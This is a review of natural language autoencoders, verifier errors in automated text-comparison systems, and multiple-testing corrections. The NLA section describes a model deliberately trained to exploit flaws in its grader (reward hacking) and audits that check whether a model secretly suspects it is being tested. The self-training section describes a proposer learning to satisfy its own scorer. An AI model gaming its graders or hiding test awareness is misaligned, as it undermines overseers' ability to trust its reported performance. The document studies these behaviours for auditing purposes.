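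Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that squared error also discards information. In a made-up example with a single number, one text fits activations that are −1 or 1 equally often. Another fits activations that are 0 three quarters of the time, and −2 or 2 an eighth of the time each. For both texts the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so training on squared error doesn't favor the text that fits the true pattern. They instead reward texts for predicting the whole distribution of possible activations. On three families of open models, this kept the benefits of ordinary NLA training while limiting the growth in false claims and bad writing.

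More training on reconstruction can make an NLA less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether NLAs reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled a model, or expose something it silently made up. Every score improved early in training, but some later fell.

### How far developers rely on these tools

Anthropic used NLAs when checking Opus 4.6 before release, mainly to suggest explanations that it could test in other ways. When an early version replied in Russian to a message in English, the NLA texts suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply. It remains unproven that the model believed the user was a native Russian speaker.

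In another trial, an AI agent had to work out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely. Anthropic had used documents about a fictional research paper to train the model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause without access to the training data. But the NLA had started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained traces of those documents. As in the experiments by Li and colleagues, the knowledge may have come from the decoder rather than the activations. That matters little for finding out what a model has learned, but it weakens any claim about what the model was thinking at a given moment.

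NLAs require a lot of computation, which limits their routine use. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a transcript of 10,000 tokens means generating about five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts.

Developers still have a growing reason to want such tools. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer Claude models can solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch fewer problems. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. At Transluce, Steinhardt (2026) proposes in *Foundation Models for Oversight* an assistant that would turn a question about a model into a testable criterion and produce data that meets it, so that users would not have to take its answer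 on trust. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use NLAs in future pre-release audits to check whether a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. But they advise users to read the texts for broad themes and be sceptical of individual factual claims.

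## Errors made by the language model that does the checking

Verifiers make mistakes, and they do nearly all the reading needed to check descriptions of datasets, although people could in principle check every text themselves.

In 2022, Zhong and colleagues tested their verifier by giving it the human-written reference description for each of their 54 tasks. If every reference separated the two classes perfectly and the verifier judged every pair correctly, the average classification accuracy would be 1. The actual average was "much lower than 1", and they concluded that automatic scoring might not yet be feasible. Larger verifiers and verifiers fine-tuned on examples did better.

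Verifier errors may not explain the whole shortfall. If a reference fits 90% of one class and 10% of the other, even a perfect verifier scores 0.9. The verifier's trouble with hyperlinks in spam is more clearly an error of its own, because anyone can see whether a message contains a hyperlink, and the proposer, a model 16 times larger, had detected them.

### Machine scores and human scores in D5

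D5's machine-judged validity, V′, was higher than V, the human estimate, for all 13 findings that people confirmed. Nine of them are below:

| Description (shortened) | V | V′ | V′ ÷ V |
|---|---|---|---|
| References pop culture | 0.21 | 0.58 | 2.8 |
| Discusses coronavirus | 0.21 | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| Mentions lack of legroom | 0.16 | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| Argues for fair treatment of immigrants | 0.16 | 0.35 | 2.2 |
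| Involves physical activity | 0.13 | 0.37 | 2.8 |
| Uses vivid imagery and metaphors | 0.09 | 0.45 | 5.0 |
| Mentions children or family | 0.08 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| Contains business or finance keywords | 0.08 | 0.35 | 4.4 |
| Mentions disasters and crimes | 0.03 | 0.09 | 3.0 |

Across all 13 findings in the table, V averages about 0.12 and V′ about 0.29. The typical gap may be even larger, because the table leaves out the eight findings that failed the human test. Keeping only the confirmed findings favours those whose V came out high by luck.

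The two measures have a rank correlation of 0.71, which Zhong and colleagues call informative but unreliable. With only 13 findings, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.25 to 0.9. The findings also come from different datasets, whereas D5 compares candidates within one dataset, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well V′ picks the best candidate for a given problem.

### Training a proposer on its own scores

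An inflated score does more damage when a system trains on it. Zhong and colleagues used Flan-T5's own scores to choose its training data. In each of 30,000 small problems, the model had to describe how four texts from one cluster differed from four texts from another. It wrote eight descriptions per problem and scored them, and the researchers trained it on the one with the highest V′.

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
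|---|---|---|---|
| V′, scored by Flan-T5 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| V, scored by people | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Training improved the descriptions (p = 0.02), but the gain was only a fifth as large when people judged them as when the model did (V′). The model had mostly learned to write descriptions that it would itself accept.

### A bad verifier can be worse than none

For VisDiff, Dunlap and colleagues kept the proposer fixed and tried three verifiers. Vicuna, a language model, read a short caption of each image and answered yes or no. LLaVA, a model that accepts images, answered the same question from the image itself. CLIP gave each image a similarity score. On the hard pairs of image sets, accuracy was:

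| Verifier | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, from captions | 31% | 61% |
| LLaVA, from images | 38% | 62% |
| None (the proposer's own order) | 54% | 68% |
| CLIP, from images | 61% | 80% |

Changing only the verifier nearly doubled top-1 accuracy. Two of the three verifiers did worse than the proposer's original ranking, so they must have moved good descriptions down. The researchers mainly credit CLIP's continuous scores, which carry more information than a yes-or-no answer. But the three verifiers are also different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of score.

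CLIP often gives low scores to descriptions that depend on position, such as "a plant to the left of the couch", and small changes in wording can change its scores considerably. When the two sets showed birds and airplanes in the sky, it ranked "images of seagulls in flight" above the more accurate "birds in flight".

The seagull error more likely arises because CLIP measures how closely an image resembles a description, not whether the description is true. A photograph of a pigeon looks more like a seagull than a photograph of an airplane does, so it counts in favour of "seagulls" even though it shows no seagull. Dunlap and colleagues blame outliers, but that is doubtful because AUROC depends only on the order of the similarities, so a few extreme values have little effect.

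### Equal and unequal errors

Two numbers describe a yes-or-no verifier's errors. Sensitivity, s, is the share of fitting texts that it marks yes. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of the other texts that it wrongly marks yes. If a description is true of a share p of a corpus, then:

Share marked yes = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If s and f are the same for both corpora, subtracting one share from the other gives:

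V′ = (s − f) × V

If the checking model has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 on both sets of texts, it shrinks a true difference of 0.20 between them to (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.20 = 0.16. Researchers then need about 56% more texts to detect the difference. Equal error rates can't create a difference where none exists, because the same formula gives zero when the true difference is zero.

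If the verifier's error rates differ between two corpora, it can produce a measured difference where none exists. Suppose a description is true of 30% of the texts in both corpora, and the verifier recognises all of them. Its false-positive rate is 5% in corpus A and 20% in corpus B. It marks 30% + 5% × 70% = 33.5% of A as fitting, and 30% + 20% × 70% = 44% of B. The measured difference is therefore 10.5 percentage points, although the true difference is zero.

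More data makes this worse:

| Texts per corpus | Measured gap, with 95% margin of error | Rules out zero? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.5 ± 13.4 points | No |
| 1,000 | 10.5 ± 4.2 points | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10.5 ± 1.3 points | Yes |

With 1,000 texts per corpus, the p-value is already around one in a million. A larger sample reduces random sampling error, but the verifier causes this gap, so the estimate would just converge on the wrong number. Held-out data doesn't help either, because the same verifier checks it and the gap will again be about 10.5 points.

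This verifier is right about 91% of the time overall, and its errors are a problem only because they fall mainly in one of the two corpora being compared. Such an imbalance is likely to be common, since researchers compare corpora because they differ in subject, style or author. For example, a verifier that wrongly labels slang as rude will make more errors on teenagers' messages than on their teachers'.

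Small imbalances matter too, because many real differences are small. False-positive rates of 5% and 10% would produce a 3.5-point gap in this example, larger than the smallest difference that people confirmed for D5.

### Why V′ was higher than V

Equal errors can't explain the D5 results, because they would have made V′ smaller than V. At least three other explanations are possible, and all of them may be partly right.

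The system selects descriptions for a high V′, so the selected ones may have scored well partly by chance on the texts used. This effect is probably too small to explain the gap between V′ and V. For the legroom description, the machine's p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵ implies a standard error of roughly 0.027. With 60 equally good candidates, chance would typically raise the top score by only about 0.06, while the gap was 0.22. In the self-training experiment, V′ was three times V even for randomly sampled descriptions, before any selection.

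Unequal errors could produce a gap of this size. A verifier might accept "mentions lack of legroom" for any complaint about an uncomfortable seat. If the low-cost airline gets more seat complaints of every kind, these mistakes will widen the gap. The crowd workers' instructions warned against this kind of error. Unequal errors can also lower V′, but a system that keeps the highest-scoring descriptions will tend to keep those with scores inflated by errors.

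The third explanation is that the human scores are too low. If crowd workers cautiously answered "Likely Yes" (0.75) for every text that fitted the description and "Likely No" (0.25) for every other text, V would be half the true difference. Caution would explain the whole average gap only if their ratings for the two kinds of text differed by just 0.40 or so.

The workers seem unlikely to have been that cautious. Zhong and colleagues wanted to discourage neutral ratings, so the worked examples in the instructions showed only certain answers and confusing cases. They also trained the verifier on the workers' average ratings, so it may have learned any caution the workers had. A direct test would compare the verifier's answers with people's on the same texts and check whether its extra yeses fall mainly in one corpus.

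### Swapping the order and separating the models

A verifier that compares two texts may favour whichever comes first. Asking each question in both orders, as the 2022 system did, cancels that preference but doesn't correct misreadings of the text. In the example with false-positive rates of 5% and 20%, comparing pairs would give a classification accuracy of about 0.45 instead of 0.50, whichever text came first. D5's verifier reads one text at a time, so it can't have this order preference.

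Using one model to propose descriptions and another to judge them removes the most obvious conflict of interest, which was present in the self-training experiment, but it isn't enough on its own. D5 used GPT-3 to propose and Flan-T5 to judge, and V′ was still higher than V every time. Two models can also make the same mistakes if they were trained on similar text.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) used both precautions and added a third. This Berkeley system describes how two chatbots' answers differ using scales called vibes, such as "formal" to "friendly". GPT-4o proposes the scales, and two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, judge which of two answers to the same prompt is higher on each scale. If a judge's choice changes when the answers swap places, the system records a tie for that judge.

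The main experiment compared Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and one of these models was also a judge, so it rated its own answers. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that models tend to favour their own output and that this may have affected the scores. The risk is probably smaller for a scale like "uses bold or italics" than for one that sounds like praise.

### Agreement between judges

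VibeCheck's third precaution is requiring its two judges to agree. It computes Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, and drops any scale with a kappa below 0.2. It also drops scales on which the two chatbots barely differ.

A kappa threshold of 0.2 is low. If each judge picked the first chatbot 40% of the time, the second 40% and a tie 20%, the judges would agree on 36% of the answers by chance. A kappa of 0.2 would mean they agreed on only 49%. The scales that VibeCheck kept had higher average kappas, between 0.42 and 0.51, in the comparisons of Llama with GPT-4 and Claude.

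When the judges differ, the system averages their scores and rounds away from zero. If one judge scores the first answer higher and the other scores a tie, the first answer wins. A single biased judge can therefore produce a difference unless the other judge favors the opposite answer.

Low agreement between judges is a sign that their votes may be unreliable. For "use of personal pronouns" the kappa was only 0.32, even though a short program could count pronouns exactly. Dunlap and colleagues report that "I", "we" and "you" were three times as common in Llama's answers, and that count is much better evidence than the judges' votes.

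High agreement between judges is weaker evidence that they are right. If two verifiers each had the error rates from the earlier example, with perfect sensitivity and false-positive rates of 5% and 20%, and made their mistakes independently, their kappa would be about 0.69. That is far above the threshold, yet both would produce the same false gap of 10.5 points. If they made identical mistakes, their kappa would be 1.

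VibeCheck also tests whether the judges' scores can predict which chatbot wrote an answer. The predictions were correct for about 80% of new answers, so the scores do contain information about the chatbots. But if a judge mistook heavy formatting for friendliness, its scores would still help identify a chatbot that used a lot of formatting, even though "friendly" would be the wrong description. Dunlap and colleagues say that their inexpensive judges are often incorrect.

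### Correcting the verifier with a few human labels

Only a comparison with the right answers can reveal an error that all the verifiers share. People can rate a small random sample of texts, and researchers can use those ratings to estimate the verifier's error and subtract it. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a general method for this at Berkeley in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. Applied to validity, with T for the human rating of a text and T′ for the verifier's, it gives:

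Corrected V = V′ + (mean of T − T′ over rated texts in A) − (mean of T − T′ over rated texts in B)

V′ here comes from a large set of texts that only the verifier has checked. In the running example, the verifier's share is too high by 3.5 points in corpus A and by 14 points in corpus B. Correcting for both errors gives an expected result of −10.5 − 3.5 + 14 = 0, which is correct.

The verifier's labels still make the estimate more precise. Suppose people rate 200 texts from each corpus and the verifier labels 10,000 others. With the human ratings alone, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.9 points, as if people had rated about 510 texts per corpus.

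This works because the verifier is usually right, so T − T′ is usually zero and varies less than T. If the verifier guessed at random, T − T′ would vary more than T, and the corrected estimate would be worse than the human ratings alone. Some versions of the method therefore multiply every T′ in the formula by a weight estimated from the data. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 leaves only the human ratings.

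People must rate a random sample of texts, or at least one in which the researchers know each text's chance of selection. The method also treats those ratings as correct, so it can't remove the raters' own biases. Because a verifier's errors differ from one description to the next, every description needs its own ratings. That makes the method too expensive to use on all of D5's findings, but it would have been practical for the 21 that people rated.

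### Wrong conclusions from labelled text

Social scientists also use language models to label texts and then compare groups, which is the same calculation as V′. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies and formed 2,361 hypotheses, such as that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They had 18 models label the texts, with at least five prompts per task, and compared each result with the result from human labels.

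| Source of labels | Found a difference that human labels did not | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns. It is the share of conclusions that would be wrong if half the hypotheses described a real difference.

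The random labels were equally inaccurate in both groups, so they hid nearly every real difference but rarely produced a false one, as the formula for equal errors predicts. GPT-4o's labels were much more accurate but produced three times as many false differences, so its errors must often have been unequal between the groups.

Some of these disagreements are minor. Baumann and colleagues count a conclusion as wrong if one set of labels gives a p-value just below 0.05 and the other just above it, even though the two results may be nearly the same. False positives were most common in such borderline cases, at close to 70%. But they also occurred when the p-values were far from 0.05, so a very small p-value from a model's labels doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is correct.

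High accuracy didn't guarantee correct conclusions either. On one task, some labels with an F1 score of 93% led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, its estimate of the size was within 10% of the human estimate in only 2.7% of cases. The age of the verifier therefore doesn't fully explain the inflated V′ values in D5. The risk fell as models became more capable, and all 18 models are now well behind the best available, so current models probably do better. How much better depends on whether they make errors equally often across groups, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

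Researchers can also get the answer they want by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt did show one. Baumann and colleagues recommend fixing these choices in advance and reporting every combination tried. D5's results came from a single set of prompts, and Zhong and colleagues say they lacked the budget to test other wordings.

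Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the errors. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones did little, and 30% to 40% of null results still became false positives. If people label 100 texts out of 10,000, the labels for the other 99% still contain the model's errors. Discarding the model's labels and using only the 100 human ones reduced the false positive rate to about 10%.

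Two correction methods similar to prediction-powered inference, Design-based Supervised Learning and Confidence-Driven Inference, reduced false positives to the intended level, but they also missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences. Part of this increase is unavoidable because the corrected estimates include uncertainty that the uncorrected ones leave out. With the standard error of 2.9 points from the earlier example, a test would detect a true difference of 8 points about 80% of the time, but a difference of 3 points only about 18%. D5's confirmed findings include differences of both sizes.

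## False findings from testing many hypotheses at once

Even a verifier that judged every text correctly would pass some false descriptions if it checked enough of them. With a p-value threshold of 0.05, a description that reflects no real difference passes 5% of the time. A system that tests 20 such descriptions has a 64% chance of accepting at least one, if the tests are independent. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the example of an automated research system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. About 100 of them would look significant even if none were true.

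### 81,000 tests in D5

D5 proposes 60 candidate descriptions that should be true more often of corpus A, then 60 that should be true more often of corpus B. Zhong and colleagues ran it on 675 problems. If they used these settings throughout, the verifier tested 60 × 2 × 675 = 81,000 candidates. At D5's significance threshold of 0.001, about 81 would pass by chance if none described a real difference.

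Chance should account for at most 81 of the 3,296 findings D5 reported, or about 2.5%. However, this calculation assumes that the proposer had no information from the texts used to test its candidates. The proposer read texts from the same exploration half, many of them selected as the most distinctive by a classifier trained on that half. Even when two corpora don't differ, a classifier can learn accidental patterns, and the texts it sorts most confidently will show them. The proposer may then describe a coincidence that also appears in the test data, so chance could produce more than 81 findings.

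A placebo test would measure this. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, recommends one for experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to fake treatment groups, run the analysis and count the discoveries, all of which must be false. The equivalent for D5 would be to shuffle the texts between the two corpora and rerun the whole system.

### Two corrections

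The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false finding by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false finding below 5% in 20 tests, a researcher accepts a finding only if its p-value is below 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. This works even if the tests are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. But with thousands of tests, the correction rejects many true findings. For 81,000 tests, the threshold would be about 0.0000006.

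Someone exploring data can often tolerate a few false findings in a long list. Benjamini and Hochberg therefore proposed in 1995 to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank k with k × q ÷ m, where q is the acceptable false discovery rate.
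3. Find the last rank at which the p-value is within its limit, and keep that finding and every finding ranked above it.

If a researcher keeps every finding with a p-value up to t, at most about m × t false findings should get through. If k findings pass, the false share is at most about m × t ÷ k. The procedure uses the largest t that keeps this estimate at or below q.

D5's automatic threshold of 0.001 was strict by this standard. With 3,296 findings from 81,000 tests, the Benjamini-Hochberg limit for a 10% false discovery rate would be at least 0.004.

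### The 21 findings that people tested

After crowd workers had rated fewer than 200 validation texts for each of the 21 hand-picked findings, Zhong and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a false discovery rate of 10%, and kept the 13 findings that they describe as having p-values below 7%. These are the p-values and limits for five of the 13:

| Rank | Description (shortened) | p-value | Limit (rank × 0.10 ÷ 21) |
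|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mentions children or family | 0.00001 | 0.005 |
| 7 | Has an informal tone | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| 8 | Involves physical activity | 0.005 | 0.038 |
| 12 | Contains business or finance keywords | 0.029 | 0.057 |
| 13 | Mentions disasters and crimes | 0.070 | 0.062 |

The last of the 13 findings, that news headlines from 2010 mention disasters and crimes more often than those from 2014, misses its limit. The procedure could still have kept it if a finding further down the list had met its own limit, but then more than 13 would have survived. Applied strictly to 21 tests, the procedure keeps 12. Keeping all 13 corresponds to a false discovery rate of about 11.4% (21 × 0.0703 ÷ 13), so the error makes little difference overall. It does affect whether the last finding survives, and that finding also has the smallest V of the 13, at 0.03.

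A Bonferroni correction with the same 10% risk would have required a p-value below 0.0048 and kept only seven findings. "Involves physical activity" would have narrowly missed that cutoff, with a p-value of 0.0049.

A false discovery rate of 10% means that, on average over many studies, up to a tenth of the reported findings would be false. For a list of 13, that is up to 1.3 findings, but the procedure doesn't identify which ones. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or related in certain ways. This assumption seems reasonable here because most of the 13 findings come from different datasets.

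The guarantee holds even though the researchers chose the 21 findings by hand, because they chose them before they had any human ratings from the validation half. If they had tested all 3,296 findings on that half and reported the best 21, they would have had to correct for 3,296 tests.

The guarantee doesn't extend to the other 3,275 findings, and the hand-picked 21 are unlikely to be typical of them.

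The other eight findings may still be true even though they failed the test. Zhong and colleagues chose sample sizes large enough for a difference of V′, the machine's estimate, to reach a p-value of 0.005. V′ was higher than the human estimate for every confirmed finding, so the samples could be too small to detect the real difference. Chance in the original 81,000 tests should account for only a few per cent, so small samples and verifier errors are both more plausible explanations for eight failures out of 21.

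### One test for a whole set of hypotheses

VisDiff drops descriptions with p-values above 0.05, and Dunlap and colleagues mention no correction for the number of candidates when they describe this filter. If VisDiff tested 30 independent candidates on two equivalent image sets, an average of 1.5 would pass. If the sets really do differ, ranking the remaining descriptions by AUROC helps somewhat, because chance findings tend to score low. With 100 images in each set, an AUROC of about 0.58 is enough to pass.

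Movva and colleagues used a stricter test for HypotheSAEs. On each of three real datasets, HypotheSAEs and three rival methods produced 20 hypotheses apiece. A language model marked which held-out texts fitted each hypothesis. The researchers then put each method's 20 sets of marks into one regression that predicted the outcome, and counted the hypotheses with a p-value below 0.0025 (0.05 ÷ 20).

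| Dataset | Held-out items | HypotheSAEs | NLParam | BERTopic | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upworthy headlines | 4,400 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | 10,000 | 15 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Speeches in Congress | 12,000 | 15 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Total out of 60 | | 45 | 24 | 23 | 20 |

The correction limits the expected number of false findings to 0.05 per dataset, or 0.15 over all three, so chance can explain almost none of the 45. HypotheSAEs searched roughly a thousand sparse autoencoder units to find its 20 hypotheses, but it doesn't need to correct for a thousand tests because that search used only the training data. The main statistical benefit of holding data back is that researchers have to correct only for the hypotheses they test on it.

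A joint regression tests whether a hypothesis helps to predict the outcome when the other 19 are already known, which penalises paraphrases. Suppose two descriptions of the same pattern have a correlation of 0.9, and each has an effect six times its standard error when tested alone (a p-value of about two in a billion). In a joint regression, each effect falls by about half and its standard error becomes 2.3 times as large. Each effect is then only 1.4 times its standard error, so both descriptions fail the significance test.

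The totals therefore measure how many distinct predictive hypotheses a method found, not how many of its hypotheses are true. Some of the rival methods' failed hypotheses may be true but repeat one another. Movva and colleagues chose this measure because a wider range of hypotheses is more likely to include a useful one.

D5 tests each description separately, so paraphrases count as extra findings. Zhong and colleagues give the example of two findings from airline reviews, one about rude and unhelpful staff and the other about rude and unprofessional staff. Because of such repeats, 3,296 overestimates the number of distinct findings, and a false discovery rate can be misleadingly low. If a list contains nine paraphrases of one true finding and a single false finding, only 10% of the entries are false, but half of the distinct findings are false.

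### Testing thousands of concepts on a few hundred texts

HypotheSAEs needs enough data to train a sparse autoencoder, choose units and hold back thousands of texts. Many social science experiments have only a few hundred responses. Carlson, an economist at Harvard, instead uses a sparse autoencoder that other researchers already trained on a language model's internal state. Each of its units represents a possible concept, and Carlson tests all of them.

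Without a correction, testing many hypotheses at once can produce mostly false findings. In Carlson's example, an experiment affects 100 of 10,000 concepts. Testing each concept at the 5% level detects all 100 in the best case, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 unaffected concepts, or 495. About 83% of the 595 findings are then false.

Carlson's method limits the chance of making k or more false findings, where the researcher chooses k in advance. With k = 1, the method has the same goal as Bonferroni's. With a larger k, the researcher accepts a few errors in exchange for more discoveries. Carlson's method also estimates from the data how closely the tests are related. Bonferroni's method has to allow for the worst possible relationship between them, so it is often stricter than necessary when many concepts appear together.

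Carlson applied this to an experiment in which some people read an expert's explanation that pent-up consumer demand had caused inflation. The next day, they wrote their own explanations. The analysis compared 5,420 concepts in 758 responses. A second experiment had people read a news article of their choice, either about inflation or about an unrelated subject. The number of discoveries depended on the correction:

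| Rule, with a 5% risk | Expert explanation | News article |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni: any false finding | 97 | 3 |
| Carlson's method: any false finding | 106 | 3 |
| Carlson's method: five or more false findings | 162 | 17 |

In the news experiment, allowing up to four false findings raised the number of discoveries from three to 17. Informally, a reader can be confident that at least 13 of the 17 are real, but can't tell which 13. Carlson considers the three that passed the stricter rules uninformative, including one about the word "a" or "an" before "result".

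These guarantees apply only to the units, not to their descriptions. In HypotheSAEs, a language model describes the units, and the researchers then test the descriptions. Carlson tests the units first and has a language model describe only those that pass. This keeps the verifier's mistakes out of the significance test, but a unit can pass and then receive the wrong description. Carlson therefore scores each description by how accurately a language model can use it to predict which held-out responses activate the unit, and treats scores above 0.75 as good. A description could meet this threshold even if the predictions based on it were wrong for one response in five.

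### Significant but small

No correction for multiple tests can tell researchers whether a difference is large enough to matter. As a dataset grows, smaller and smaller differences become significant. If about 30% of texts fit a description, these are the smallest differences that would pass D5's threshold of 0.001:

| Texts per corpus | Smallest difference that passes |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20 percentage points |
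| 8,500 | 2.2 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 percentage points |

The sample size in the middle row is about that of an average exploration half in D5. With a million texts per corpus, a difference of half a percentage point would have a p-value of around 10⁻¹⁴ and would easily pass a Bonferroni correction for 81,000 tests. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They point out that finding more discussion of the economy in news from 2008 than in news from 2007 would matter far more if V were 0.99 than if it were 0.0000001.

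The HypotheSAEs findings about headlines show why researchers should report more than one measure of effect size. All 15 passed the corrected threshold, but individually they had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. All 20 hypotheses together reached 0.69. The finding with the largest separation, 0.26, was that headlines mentioning photographs or other images did better. Its AUROC was only 0.51, probably because few headlines mention images. The separation would matter to an editor deciding whether to mention a photograph, and the AUROC to someone predicting which of many headlines will succeed.

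One remedy is to test whether a difference exceeds a minimum useful size instead of whether it exceeds zero. If an airline cared only about differences of more than five percentage points, the p-value for "mentions lack of legroom" would rise from 0.001 to about 0.02. The finding about disasters and crimes would fail the same test because its estimated V is only 0.03.

### Errors that every test shares

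Corrections for multiple tests assume that each p-value is valid on its own. A verifier that mislabels slang as rude breaks this assumption whenever one corpus contains more slang than the other. With enough texts, the resulting false findings will have tiny p-values, so the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure will rank them near the top. Shuffling the texts between the corpora wouldn't expose the error, since both would then contain the same mixture of slang and formal writing.

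A correction limits false findings only about the relationship tested, which may not be the one researchers care about. Guo and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to select sparse autoencoder features whose activations were associated with a language model's answers. The procedure limits false claims of association, but their example about Turkey showed that a feature can be associated with an answer and barely affect it.

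### Using held-out data more than once

Held-out data gives an unbiased test only while it has no influence on the hypotheses. Suppose researchers test 20 hypotheses, see which ones fail, improve the system and test 20 new ones on the same texts. After ten versions they have run 200 tests, so the Bonferroni threshold should be 0.00025 instead of the 0.0025 for 20 tests. Even that may not be enough, because the results for each version influenced the design of the next. Later hypotheses may fit chance patterns in the held-out texts, as if the system had trained on them.

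It is hard to track how many hypotheses have been tested on a public dataset. Movva and colleagues cite five earlier studies of the Upworthy headlines, and no team can count every test that others have run on that data.

Language models can now repeat this cycle quickly without a person. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), language models analysed experiments for a product team. When a model could try several analyses on the full data and choose which to report, its 95% confidence intervals produced false positives more often than the intended 5%.

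The simplest solution is to collect new data for every test. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires an AI agent to finalize each proposed change to itself before anyone collects the sample that will test it. For descriptions of text, this would mean setting aside a separate batch of text for each version of the system, which is practical only with a large corpus.

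Researchers who must reuse data can limit the information a system gets from each test. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) tells an agent only whether each proposal passed, not its score. After five tests, there are only 2⁵ = 32 possible sequences of results. The method divides the acceptable risk among all of them, so the guarantee holds whichever one occurs. The number of possible sequences doubles with every test, so the requirement gets stricter as testing continues.

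*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites studies in which researchers reused machine learning benchmarks many times with less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. Those studies concern model accuracy, which researchers usually measure on thousands of examples. They are less reassuring about a borderline p-value based on fewer than 200 human ratings, because slightly rewording a description could move the p-value across the significance threshold.

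### Tests that allow repeated looks

Researchers may also want to check results as ratings come in and stop once the answer is clear. Ordinary p-values aren't valid when used this way. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps collecting data and checking the p-value is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if there is no real effect.

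They use e-values instead, which work like winnings from a bet. Suppose a researcher compares pairs of texts, one from each corpus, and counts only pairs in which the description fits exactly one text. If there is no real difference, that text comes from corpus A half the time. The researcher starts with an imaginary $1, multiplies it by 1.2 whenever the fitting text comes from A, and multiplies it by 0.8 whenever it comes from B. If there is no real difference, the total stays at $1 on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The researcher can therefore check the total after every pair and stop as soon as it reaches $20, without raising the risk of a false finding above 5%.

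After 60 results for A and 30 for B, the total would be about $70, which is strong evidence. A conventional test planned for exactly 90 pairs would give even stronger evidence, with a p-value of about 0.001, because it doesn't allow stopping at any time.

Researchers can also multiply e-values from successive experiments. In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025), language model agents test one hypothesis through a series of smaller ones and combine the results this way. The multiplication is valid only if each new e-value averages no more than 1 under the null hypothesis, given all the data the agents have already seen. An agent that looked at a dataset before choosing which test to run on it could break this condition.

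In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply e-values to many hypotheses at once. They had language models look for patterns in the behaviour of other models, such as which recipes a model writes at greater length in French than in English. They first tried existing methods in which the searching model decides what it has discovered, with no statistical test. To estimate how many discoveries were false, they tried to reproduce each one with 100 new queries. The estimated false discovery rates ranged from about 0.4 to nearly 1.

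They then spent half of each method's queries on testing its discoveries and applied a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values. With 20 hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 200, but if five pass together, each needs only 40. Unlike the original procedure, this one works however the hypotheses are related, so it suits descriptions that overlap in meaning. It brought the rates down to around the target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average.

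Part of that loss comes from setting a maximum number of hypotheses in advance. If researchers allow for 100 and test only 20, the required e-values are five times as high as necessary. Madras and colleagues therefore developed DISCO, which corrects for the number it actually tests. In its standard form, the model choosing the next hypothesis is given only a rough measure of the evidence for earlier ones, not the outputs that produced it. DISCO made more true discoveries than comparable methods with the same 10% target. Its guarantee doesn't cover rewording a failed description and retesting it on the same texts. Madras and colleagues leave both data reuse and changes to hypotheses as open problems.
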